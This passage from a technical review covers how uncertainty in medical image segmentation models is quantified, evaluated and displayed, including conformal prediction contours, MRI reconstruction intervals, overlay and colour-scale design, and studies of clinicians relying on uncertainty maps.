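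Conformal prediction can turn a segmentation into an inner and an outer contour. Davenport (2024), in *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation*, developed a version and tested it on images of polyps in the bowel. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. In each calibration image, find the highest polyp probability among the pixels outside the true outline.
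2. Sort these 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, say .92. In a new image, the inner region contains every pixel above .92.
3. In each calibration image, measure how far the true polyp extends beyond the predicted outline. If the 90th smallest distance is 12 pixels, the outer contour of a new image lies 12 pixels outside its predicted outline.

The inner region then has at least a 90% probability of lying entirely inside the polyp, and the outer contour has at least a 90% probability of enclosing all of it. Both guarantees cover whole regions because each calibration value comes from the worst pixel in an image. For both to hold together with 90% probability, the two error rates must add up to at most 10%. Davenport used 2% for the inner region and 8% for the outer because the model had more trouble finding where polyps end.

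Davenport chose the scores using 298 images, then randomly divided 1,500 others into 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, repeating the division 1,000 times. Average coverage met the target. The network's own probabilities gave tight inner regions but very large outer ones, because the probabilities rose again far from the polyp. Distance from the predicted outline worked much better for the outer region. If an image has an outer region but no inner one, no part of the image can be confirmed as polyp, and Davenport suggests that a doctor follow it up.

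As with other conformal methods, the 90% is a rate over images like those used for calibration, so it could be much lower for flat polyps or at a hospital with different equipment. The fixed distance also gives a sharp edge the same margin as a blurred one, so the width of the band doesn't show which part of the edge is doubtful. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) similarly grows the predicted region by a calibrated number of steps. It needs only the finished outline, so it suits commercial software that doesn't output its probabilities.

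Other methods give weaker or different guarantees. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks the predicted region until, with a chosen probability, the false pixels left in it make up no more than a set share, such as 5%, of the original prediction. Their share of the shrunken region can be higher. If the original prediction had 1,000 pixels and the shrunken region has 300, a 5% limit allows 50 false pixels, which is 17% of what the user sees.

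*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) gives the user several complete outlines of one object. It measures overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, which is 72/108 = .67 for the two outlines in the Dice example. For cells under a microscope, the target was for 80% of the sets to include an outline with an overlap above .760. Coverage was close to the target in the tests, but the guarantee doesn't show which outline in a set has that much overlap.

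### Intervals for reconstructed pixels

Some models predict an image. In a fast MRI scan, for example, the scanner skips some measurements and a network reconstructs the picture from the rest. Each pixel's brightness can then have its own interval. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, train a network to predict the lower and upper limits. They then multiply all the widths by the smallest factor that keeps enough calibration pixels inside their intervals, with a safety margin in case the calibration images happen to be easier than usual. If the goal is to cover 90% of pixels, with a 10% risk of missing that target, the simplest version with 1,000 calibration images lets only 6.6% of calibration pixels fall outside.

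This guarantee is an average over pixels and images, so the intervals can meet the target even if they miss every pixel of a small lesion. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out this weakness and therefore also check the miss rate separately for intervals of different widths.

*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to brain and knee scans made 2 to 10 times faster than normal. The intervals for the brain scans were initially too narrow, and calibration widened them by a factor of 1.31 at double speed and 1.87 at ten times normal speed. At four times normal speed, the average correlation between a pixel's interval width and its actual error was .91 for brains and .80 for knees. A simpler network that predicted the size of the error directly had correlations of only .69 and .24.

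The conformal step multiplies every interval width by the same factor, which makes the intervals wide enough but does not change this correlation. The trained network determines where the intervals are widest. The abstract's claim of correlations above 90% at four times normal speed and beyond holds for the brain scans but not for the knee scans.

### Easy background pixels

The most obvious test of an uncertainty map for segmentation is whether it marks the pixels that the model got wrong. This test can make a poor map look excellent, because most pixels in a typical image are easy background. Suppose a model segments an image of 10,000 pixels. It is completely certain about 9,500 background pixels and labels them all correctly. It gives the 500 pixels along an edge random confidence scores that average .90, but labels only 300 of them correctly.

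| Measure | All 10,000 pixels | The 500 edge pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | .015 | .30 |
| AUROC for finding wrong pixels | .98 | .50 |

The map seems almost perfect over the whole image but is no better than chance at telling right pixels from wrong ones along the edge. Germani and colleagues report that entropy was 0.45 higher in wrong pixels than in right ones on uterus scans, and 0.38 higher on bladder scans. The same effect may explain part of this difference, since any map that marks edges gives wrong pixels higher values than distant background. Testing only a band around the outline would be more useful.

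Calibration scores can also miss errors when most confidences are close to 1. Suppose half of the pixels have a confidence of .91 and an accuracy of .99, while the other half have a confidence of .99 and an accuracy of .91. In a single bin from .9 to 1, both averages are .95, so the measured error is zero. Christensen and colleagues avoid this by putting an equal number of pixels in each of 20 bins, which would reveal a gap of .08 here. But easy background would still lower the average error. In the table's example, the 500 edge pixels would fill one bin and the other 19 would have no error, so the average would still be .015.

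### Experts and whole images

If several experts have outlined the same image, researchers can compare the uncertainty map with the experts' disagreement. When two of four radiologists mark a pixel as tumour, the variance of their labels is .25. The variance is .19 when only one marks it and 0 when all four agree. The normalised cross-correlation measures how closely the pattern of these variances matches that of the uncertainty map, with 1 for a perfect match. A close match shows that the map reflects ambiguity, but the map may still miss mistakes on clear images.

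To decide which images a doctor should check, the system has to combine each image's pixel uncertainties into one score. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing uncertainty in segmentation, shows that this neglected step can decide the result. Adding up the values gives larger objects higher scores. If every edge pixel has an entropy of 1 bit, a nodule with 30 edge pixels scores 30 and one with 120 scores 120, although their edges are equally uncertain. Kahl and colleagues instead tried scoring each image by its most uncertain small patch or by the average of all values above a threshold, and the best choice depended on the dataset.

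They also question whether finding wrong pixels is a realistic task, because in practice people hand over whole images rather than single pixels. This objection is fair when people refer images, but less fair when doctors correct outlines by hand, as in planning radiotherapy.

*ValUES* covers five uses of uncertainty: detecting unfamiliar images, detecting poor segmentations, choosing images to label, calibration, and matching expert disagreement. Kahl and colleagues tested five types of model on artificial shapes, lung nodules and street scenes. Ensembles were the most reliable overall. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image was often an alternative that needed less computation. SSNs were best at matching expert disagreement but poor at detecting bad segmentations, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Aleatoric and epistemic measures behaved as expected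 on the artificial shapes, but on lung nodules the epistemic measures often matched expert disagreement about as well as the aleatoric ones.

### Nineteen combinations compared

Christensen and colleagues extended this work by combining methods for the two kinds of uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used an ordinary network, an SSN, a Probabilistic U-Net or a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an outline step by step. For epistemic uncertainty, they used an ensemble of five models, dropout, one of two versions of SWAG (which samples slightly different weights), or no method. They excluded the ordinary network with no epistemic method because it gives only one prediction, which left 19 combinations.

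They trained all 19 on three datasets: 15,096 CT slices of lung nodules, 2,260 MRI slices of tumours behind the nose, and 1,345 photographs of the retina. Four or five experts had outlined each image. In the lung slices, radiologists mostly disagreed about whether there was a nodule at all. Values given separately for each pixel don't show this kind of doubt.

The combinations had three tasks. Epistemic uncertainty should detect unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty should match expert disagreement, and total uncertainty should be calibrated. The table gives each combination's average rank over these tasks, where 1 is best and 19 is worst:

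| Combination | Lung nodules | Tumours behind the nose | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary network with dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble of SSNs | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Single SSN | 15.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| Ensemble of Probabilistic U-Nets | 8.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Single Probabilistic U-Net | 15.2 | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| Ensemble of diffusion models | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
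| Single diffusion model | 12.3 | 15.3 | 17.7 |

An ensemble of ordinary networks did best on two of the three datasets and was close to the best on the third, so the more elaborate models helped little on these tasks. But the tasks reduce every model's output to pixel values, so they don't test whether its alternative outlines are realistic. Producing realistic alternatives is the main reason to use a Probabilistic U-Net or an SSN.

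To see whether the two kinds of uncertainty were doing different jobs, Christensen and colleagues compared the measure that theory recommends for each task with the alternative. Their entanglement proxy is

Δ = (arctan(*U*₁/*U*₂) − 45°) / 45°

where *U*₁ is the performance of the recommended measure and *U*₂ that of the alternative. The sign is reversed for calibration error, where lower is better. If epistemic uncertainty detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of .80 and aleatoric uncertainty with .60, Δ is .18. If they do equally well, it is 0.

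The recommended measure performed best for most models and tasks, and ensembles generally had the most favourable values. This is more encouraging than the near-perfect correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found in classification, but compatible with them, because two measures can be strongly correlated while one still works slightly better. Christensen and colleagues also warn that Δ does not directly measure how dependent the measures are.

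The epistemic part also averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part in every combination with an epistemic method, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part alone. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it didn't help. The images were also cropped around the organ or lesion, which makes segmentation easier, and most of the unfamiliar images were made by adding blur, noise or similar changes to familiar ones.

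### Saliency maps

A saliency map can look like an uncertainty map, but it marks the pixels that drove a prediction, whether or not the prediction is doubtful. In some networks, the prediction can be calculated exactly from the map's values. Suppose a network divides a chest X-ray into four regions and assigns them 6, 2, 0 and 0 units of evidence for pneumonia. It averages these and adds a fixed number, here −1, so the logit is 2 − 1 = 1 and the probability is .73. With twice as much evidence in each region, the logit is 3 and the probability is .95. If the display scales the colours to the region with the most evidence, the two saliency maps look identical.

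Many developers still show saliency maps in the hope that users will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps reveal individual errors. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, and tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false, so there were many errors to detect.

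Chapagai and colleagues scored each saliency map by its enrichment, which is the share of the evidence inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 90% of the evidence falls in a region covering 60% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. They compared it with the decision margin, which is how far the model's logit lies from the cut-off for reporting a finding. These are the AUROCs for separating true from false findings reported by the convolutional network:

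| Test site | Enrichment | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | .484 | .646 |
| Stanford | .487 | .607 |
| Hanoi | .618 | .685 |

The transformer's enrichment was close to chance everywhere, at .522 to .536. The maps were also imprecise. At Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the marked abnormality in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by radiologists.

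Combining enrichment with confidence did not help either. At the training hospital, false findings had slightly more concentrated maps than true ones with similar confidence, so the combined detector learned to rate findings with concentrated maps as more likely to be false. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and adding enrichment lowered the AUROC by .023. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi did not clearly improve results for reported findings, but refitting at Stanford helped detect missed ones.

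Confidence was only a modest guide to which findings were false, but it was more useful than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the largest confidence margins lowered this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment.

Enrichment is a crude summary because evidence in the wrong lung counts as much as evidence in the correct one. A radiologist might notice the difference on a map, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test the maps with readers.

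## How uncertainty is drawn over an image or written beside a prediction

An overlay should show where a model's predictions are uncertain without covering the parts of the image the user needs to see. A number or phrase beside a prediction takes up less space but leaves out most of what the model has computed. Small design choices can make the same uncertainty look serious or trivial.

### An interface for prostate slides

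The Google PAIR essay on prostate tissue describes more than a dozen attempts to show pathologists a model's confidence. The existing interface outlined regions with the same predicted label (benign or pattern 3, 4 or 5), which left the tissue visible but didn't show how confident the model was.

Adam Pearce first coloured each patch by its predicted pattern. To show the top-class probability, he either shrank the coloured square or tinted it towards white. Pathologists found the tint easier to read, because zooming changed the white gaps between the shrunken squares. But size is more exact, since it is hard to tell whether a pale yellow and a pale red show the same probability. Neither version showed the model's second choice, which interested pathologists especially when the model was unsure.

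Blending the colours of the two most likely classes also shows the second choice, but it works badly when three classes have similar probabilities. If the probabilities of patterns 3, 4 and 5 change from [.34, .33, .32] to [.34, .32, .33], the second choice switches from pattern 4 to pattern 5 and the patch turns much darker, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

Pearce also tried nested squares. The background shows the top class, and the size of a smaller square on top shows the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest. This ratio is .36/.61 = .59 for the doubtful patch from the first section and .02/.96 = .02 for the confident one. The design leaves out the other two classes, so a patch with [.50, .48, .01, .01] looks the same as one with [.34, .33, .31, .01], which is almost a three-way tie.

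A stacked bar in each patch shows all four probabilities. Pathologists disliked this version, and one called it "nauseating". The bars blurred into visual artefacts from a distance and gave too much detail close up. The model's developers liked the bars and asked for a version comparing two models. A compromise used four tiny squares per patch, with probabilities rounded to quarters. This can show a third class but omits probabilities of 5% or 8%.

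These designs all cover the tissue, and pathologists doubted that they would use them in daily work. Pearce therefore tried other ways to show confidence:

| Display | What it shows | Problem or reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Contour lines | How each class's probability changes across the slide | Unreadable where classes overlap |
| Filled contours | The same, as soft coloured areas | Pathologists liked the look, but it was unclear where a tumour was more likely than not |
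| Pie charts that merge nearby patches | The mix of classes in each area | The gaps between the circles confused pathologists |
| Inset beside the slide | Nested squares for the area around the mouse pointer | Easy for beginners, but experienced users could read a switchable overlay more easily |
| Outline around doubtful patches | Where the top-class probability is below a cut-off | Pathologists missed the second choice and didn't know what to do with these areas |
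| Moving particles | Each class drifting in its own direction | Very distracting, and confident areas looked like doubtful ones from a distance |

After interviewing pathologists, Pearce judged that the nested squares best balanced information and clarity. The essay reports opinions but not whether any display made grading more accurate.

### Animations and false alternatives

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome. Viewers judge how likely something is by how often it appears. Pearce tried a similar animation. In each frame, it picked a class for every patch at random, using that patch's four probabilities. He points out that this isn't a real hypothetical outcome plot, because it picks each patch's class separately, even though a patch is more likely to be benign if its neighbours are.

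Suppose 100 adjoining patches are either all pattern 4 or all pattern 5, each with probability .5. If the animation picks each patch's pattern independently, about 95% of frames contain between 40 and 60 patches of each pattern. The viewer sees a flickering mixture and practically never sees either of the two real possibilities. A correct animation needs a model that produces whole alternative outlines, such as the stochastic segmentation networks in the previous section.

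Pearce instead changed the class weights across the whole slide. Multiplying pattern 4's probability by 4 and rescaling changes the doubtful patch from [.01, .02, .36, .61] to about [0, .01, .69, .29], so its label switches from pattern 5 to pattern 4. The confident patch stays at pattern 5. Pathologists found the continuous control overwhelming, so Pearce reduced it to nine versions of the slide and asked them to think of these as nine expert opinions. The versions show whether the slide's overall grade is sensitive to the weights. But they are not random draws, so a grade that appears in six of the nine versions doesn't necessarily have a 67% probability.

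Hypothetical outcome plots, which animate possible outcomes, have some experimental support. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Hullman and colleagues in which people estimated some probabilities more accurately from these animations than from error bars or violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is. Jessica Hullman, who named the technique, writes in *Subtleties of discretized density plots* that the animations can also show how several uncertain quantities vary together, which might otherwise take many separate plots.

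However, viewers must watch many frames to estimate a probability precisely. If an event has a probability of .5, the share of frames in which it appears has a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 frames and 5 after 100. At two frames per second, those take 10 and 50 seconds to watch.

### Colour, scale and visibility

A semi-transparent overlay mixes its colour with the image underneath:

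displayed brightness = (1 − opacity) × image brightness + opacity × overlay brightness

A white overlay with an opacity of 0.3 raises a dark pixel from 20 to about 90 on a scale from 0 to 255, but a bright pixel only from 200 to about 216. The same uncertainty is therefore much easier to see on dark tissue. A coloured overlay reduces this problem if its hue doesn't occur in the image, but it still changes how the tissue looks.

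The rainbow scale, which runs from blue to red, is a common but poor choice for uncertainty. The table gives the brightness of pure screen colours as a share of the brightness of white:

| Uncertainty | Colour | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 7% |
| .25 | Cyan | 79% |
| .5 | Green | 72% |
| .75 | Yellow | 93% |
| 1 | Red | 21% |

Yellow is the brightest colour, so it can attract more attention than red, which marks the highest uncertainty. The abrupt changes in hue and brightness also create bands where the uncertainty changes smoothly. In a black-and-white copy, the most uncertain areas are darker than those at .25. People with red–green colour blindness may confuse the middle of the scale with the top.

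A single hue that gets steadily lighter or darker avoids most of these problems. *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty* (2021) summarises a study by Retchless and Brewer in which colour showed both the mapped value and its uncertainty. Readers interpreted the uncertainty better when it was shown in a few distinct steps and varied in lightness.

The range of the scale matters as much as its colours. Many plotting programs stretch the colours to fit each image, so that the highest value always gets the strongest colour. Suppose uncertainty runs from 0 to .02 in image A and from 0 to .40 in image B:

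| Image | Uncertainty | Colour strength if stretched | Colour strength on a fixed scale from 0 to .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .01 | 50% | 2% |
| A | .02 | 100% | 4% |
| B | .20 | 50% | 40% |
| B | .40 | 100% | 80% |

If the scale is stretched to fit each image, a trivial uncertainty of .02 looks the same as one of .40. A fixed scale keeps the images comparable but can make small differences invisible. Kay and colleagues faced the same choice in designing a display of bus arrival times. They gave every bus the same time axis because separate axes could make a precise prediction look vague.

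The brain-tumour display in *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, 2025) gives 53 healthy brain regions their own colours and shows the tumour in yellow. It adds red to each voxel in proportion to its uncertainty, on a fixed scale from no red at 0 to the most red at 1. The network learns this uncertainty from its own errors, averaged over blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. An isolated wrong voxel therefore has a training target of 1/27, or about .04, and would hardly look red. If nine voxels in the block are wrong, the target is .33.

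In about 50 patients' images, the red usually marked the edge of the tumour when the outline was right, and often marked areas that the model had wrongly included or missed. Uncertainty correlated with error at .75, but the formula counts only voxels inside the true tumour, so it leaves out healthy tissue that the model wrongly marked as tumour. Zhou concludes that the display is very helpful to doctors but reports no test of it with them.

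A threshold can replace a continuous scale when users need to decide which cases to check. *ScatterUQ* (Li, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) lets users set two thresholds with sliders, one for how unusual an input may be and one for the minimum class probability. If the minimum is .7 and a photograph has probabilities of .50 for "shirt" and .48 for "T-shirt", the system labels it "other" and shows training images of both classes for comparison. The drawback is that cases at .69 and .71 look completely different.

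Designers must also decide whether the overlay is always visible. Pearce's pathologists could switch theirs on with a button, which keeps the tissue unobscured until then but gives no warning to anyone who doesn't press it. Users can easily ignore even a visible display if it is separate from the prediction. Kay and colleagues rejected a design with the predicted arrival time at the edge of the screen and moved the time onto the uncertainty plot so users would see both together.

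### Palettes that hide doubtful values

Some maps use hue for the predicted value and weaker colours for higher uncertainty. A value-suppressing uncertainty palette also uses fewer colours as uncertainty rises. For example, it might divide predicted risks into eight colours at the lowest uncertainty, then four, then two, and finally a single grey. Risks of 30% and 45% would have different colours at the lowest uncertainty and the same colour at every higher level. *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) describes the legend as rings, with many colours in the outer ring and fewer towards the centre.

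*Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (Correll, Moritz and Heer, 2018) reports that people gave uncertainty more weight in decisions when they used a value-suppressing palette than when they used an ordinary two-variable map. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether maps that show uncertainty hide patterns that could be due to chance. It adapted the colour-blindness test in which a number made of coloured dots stands out from other dots. The researchers showed 137 people 125 images that varied in colouring, in how much the number differed from the background, and in level of uncertainty. A good display should make the number harder to see as uncertainty rises.

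With the ordinary two-variable palette, uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often people read the number correctly. The value-suppressing palette hid the number mainly at the highest uncertainty, where every dot had the same colour and even large differences disappeared. Another method filled each dot with a mosaic of 50 values drawn from that dot's distribution. The number faded steadily as uncertainty rose, broadly in line with statistical tests, but it was too visible at high uncertainty and too faint at low uncertainty.

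These results favour mosaics for hiding doubtful patterns. But all the dots in an image had the same uncertainty, so the experiment did not test the main purpose of an overlay, which is to help users tell reliable areas from unreliable ones.

The patterns visible with a value-suppressing palette depend heavily on its scale. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) maps the same data on two scales, and a pattern visible in one map almost disappears in the other. The values also need a natural order for merging their colours to make sense, as it does for low and medium risk but not for liver and kidney.

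### Ranges and dots

A prediction that changes over time can be drawn with a range around it. *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with five clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that continuously estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. The interviews used three hand-drawn sketches. The baseline, errorCloud, showed the risk with its error range. The errorBlob sketch used changes in shape to emphasise periods of low uncertainty, and errorFade used changes in colour to emphasise periods of high uncertainty.

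All five clinicians initially preferred errorCloud because it showed both the value and the error. But it led them to talk mainly about the risk score, whereas errorBlob led all five to discuss how the score related to its uncertainty. None trusted errorFade, because the changing colour reminded them of a faulty monitor. These are five people's reactions to rough sketches, but they suggest the display users prefer at first may not be the one that makes them think about uncertainty.

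The clinicians also said that a rising risk would make them check the patient no matter how uncertain the score was. They wanted to know what caused the uncertainty, such as missing data after a sensor had fallen off, and a wider range alone doesn't show the cause.

A quantile dot plot divides a probability distribution into equal shares and draws a dot for each, so that people can estimate a probability by counting dots. In the example from the section on intervals, an operation has a predicted length of 50 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. With 20 dots, each dot stands for 5% of the probability. Three dots lie beyond 55 minutes, so the chance of a longer operation is about 3 in 20, or 15%, close to the exact figure of 16%. A plot with few dots can fail to show rare outcomes. Here, no dot lies beyond 60 minutes, although the operation has a 2.3% chance of lasting longer than that.

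Kay and colleagues tested these plots with 541 people, mostly users of a bus-arrival app, who estimated probabilities such as the chance of a bus arriving within ten minutes. With 20 dots, their estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and were only about 1.15 times more precise than with a smooth curve. Plots with 100 dots were no more precise than the curve, perhaps because people judged the area instead of counting dots. People also found the smooth curve more attractive.

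*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) later tested how people decide when to catch a bus. People decided more consistently with quantile dot plots. The standard deviation of results for the same person was 3 percentage points, 4 lower than in the control condition. People also did better with the dot plots than with uncertainty stated in text, where the results depended on which probability the text gave.

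### Percentages, frequencies and words

A percentage such as "poison oak (80%)" is the shortest way to state confidence. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of design guidance, warns that new users may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. It also asks what users should do differently at 85.8% than at 87%. Extra digits suggest precision the model rarely has, and the percentage is only as reliable as the model's calibration.

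Frequencies can make probabilities easier to combine. Suppose 5% of images contain a tumour, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Many people would find it hard to say how likely a flagged image is to contain a tumour. Written as frequencies, 50 of 1,000 images contain a tumour, and the model flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the 135 flagged images, or about 30%, contain a tumour. Kay and colleagues cite research by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which people were more likely to reason correctly about such problems when the numbers were given as frequencies.

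Words such as "likely" are easy to read, but people interpret them very differently. In 1951, a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Publishing a definition helps. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" only for probabilities of at least 66%. But readers may not look up the definition, so printing the number beside the word is safer.

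Categories such as high, medium and low have the same problem unless users know the cut-offs. Google PAIR recommends making clear what users should do in each category, such as accept a high-confidence prediction and check a low-confidence one.

Another option is to list the most likely answers, which encourages users to judge for themselves. But a list of three cities looks the same whether their probabilities are .90, .05 and .05 or .34, .33 and .33. A conformal prediction set is a list built to include the correct answer at a stated rate, though it still doesn't show how probable each answer is.

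A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), so an interface can highlight tokens whose probability is below a cut-off. The highlights show where the model could easily have written something else, which is only loosely related to where it is wrong. Suppose a model writes "Take 500 mg daily" and gives "Take" a probability of .45, perhaps because "Use" was almost as likely, and "500" a probability of .90. With a cut-off of .5, the interface highlights "Take" but not the dose, even if the dose is wrong. In code, a variable name may have a low probability because many other names would work.

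No format suits everyone. Hopkins and Suresh, in *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Systems*, note that inexperienced users may most need a warning about doubtful predictions but may also be the most easily overwhelmed by detail. They also criticise displays that combine different kinds of uncertainty into one mark, such as an error bar, because random noise and an unfamiliar input require different responses. Google PAIR advises testing several formats with the intended users, and leaving confidence out if it doesn't affect their decisions or is likely to mislead them.

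## What people do when they are shown uncertainty

Uncertainty displays are meant to support appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Experiments show that these displays can change what people do, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weaker.

### Why more trust is not the goal

A person can misuse a model's advice by following it when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right:

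| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person overrides it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and three groups of people see its answers with three different displays:

| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
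|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |
| C | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |

People follow the model equally often with displays A and B, but B leads to 24 more correct decisions because it helps them notice the model's wrong answers. Display C produces the most trust, so it would rank first in a survey of how much people trust the model, but it leads to 12 fewer correct decisions than B.

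People can make more accurate decisions with a model's help without getting better at recognizing when it is wrong. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) discusses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. The model was right 87% of the time, and people on their own were right 51% of the time. Showing people the model's accuracy or explanations of its predictions improved their decisions, but it also made them accept more of its wrong predictions. When a model is that much more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy.

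*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) measured trust through ratings. Of the 196 participants, 100 saw a display that plotted a whole set of handwritten digits as points, marked each as certain or uncertain, and showed a few examples. The display compared two models with the same stated accuracy. One marked badly written digits as uncertain, while the other did the opposite. Participants trusted the sensible model more on average, rating it 2.9 and the other 3.5 on a scale from 1 (most trust) to 6.

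Newen and colleagues conclude that the display helps people calibrate their trust, but the less sensible model also had many more uncertain points. When asked what they had based their ratings on, 36 people mentioned the number of uncertain points and 29 mentioned the examples. Anyone who simply trusts the model with fewer uncertain points would give the highest rating to a model that marked no points as uncertain. Nobody in the experiment classified digits with a model's help, so the ratings don't show whether the display would improve decisions. People who saw the display were no more satisfied with the explanation, and trusted it no more, than people who saw only accuracy percentages.

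### An overlay for prostate radiotherapy

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested an overlay with four experienced radiation oncologists at a Swedish hospital. Doctors planning radiation treatment for prostate cancer need outlines of the prostate, which the beam should hit, and the rectum, which it should spare. For each organ, the researchers trained ten networks, each on a different nine-tenths of the scans from 434 patients, and averaged their predictions to produce an outline. The overlay showed the standard deviation of the networks' ten predicted probabilities at each voxel, on a fixed rainbow scale from 0 to 0.5.

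The oncologists first corrected the outlines for 35 other patients without the overlay. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again with the overlay, which they could make stronger or fainter. The table also uses Dice scores from Rogowski and colleagues' preprint. A score of 1 means that the corrected outline is identical to the model's.

| Oncologist | Median time per patient without overlay | Change with overlay | Dice score with the model's prostate outline, without and with overlay | Confidence in the final prostate outline |
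|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimated) | None (estimated) | .98, .98 | No clear change |
| C | 4.5 min | −0.7 min (15%) | .98, .99 | No clear change |
| D | 7.0 min | −1.0 min (14%) | .98, .99 | Lower |
| E | 6.0 min | −2.0 min (33%) | .97, 1.00 | Slightly higher |

Oncologist E saved the most time and moved closest to the model. E's rounded median of 1.00 means E left the prostate outline almost unchanged in at least half of the patients.

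For the prostate, the overlay seemed to affect mainly the areas where the networks agreed, although Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to uncertain areas. In voxels with a standard deviation below .1, the oncologists made 50% fewer edits than before. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

Three oncologists said the overlay was helpful, partly because it let them find the relevant areas faster. Oncologist D did not find it helpful, yet D's ratings changed the most. Asking users whether a display influences them is therefore a poor way to find out.

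### Fewer edits are not always better

The study compared the corrected outlines with the model's outlines, not with an independent reference, so it can't show whether the missing edits were needed. In one patient, oncologist B's corrected prostate outline had a Dice score of .91 with the model's outline in the first session and .98 in the second. The overlay may have stopped B from making a needless change or from correcting a mistake.

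Low values on this overlay don't guarantee that the outline is right. Like any map of standard deviations, it shows low values where all the networks give a probability near .5 and where they all make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because any two of the networks had eight-ninths of their training scans in common.

In the journal version, Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that greater reliance is beneficial only if the training outlines match local practice, and that otherwise the overlay could make doctors overconfident. The outlines matched well in this study because oncologists at the same hospital had drawn them. Another reported concern was that inexperienced doctors might hesitate to edit anything outside the coloured areas.

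High uncertainty can also influence the outline directly. In another patient, oncologist E included an area with high uncertainty in the rectum after leaving it out in the first session, which made the outline more than a quarter larger. Again, there was no reference to show which version was better.

### The overlay or the second attempt?

The oncologists always saw the overlay in the second session, so they may have been faster simply because they had already seen the patients. Rogowski and colleagues list this as a limitation, and a later study suggests it matters a lot.

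Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, asked six clinicians to correct outlines for ten patients with rectal cancer. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Swedish study. According to an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's annual congress, there were two sessions, two months apart. In each one, every clinician corrected five outlines with an uncertainty map and five without. This design separates the effect of the map from the effect of repetition:

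| Comparison | Median time per patient |
|---|---|
| With the map | 4.2 min |
| Without the map | 4.1 min |
| First session | 6.2 min |
| Second session | 3.4 min |

The map made practically no difference to the time, while repetition cut it by 45%, more than the largest saving in the Swedish study. The amount of editing also fell by 63% between the sessions but was similar with and without the map. Repetition alone could therefore have produced changes as large as those that Rogowski and colleagues observed. However, their study found no clear trend for the rectum, which is slight evidence against this explanation because the oncologists had also seen those outlines before.

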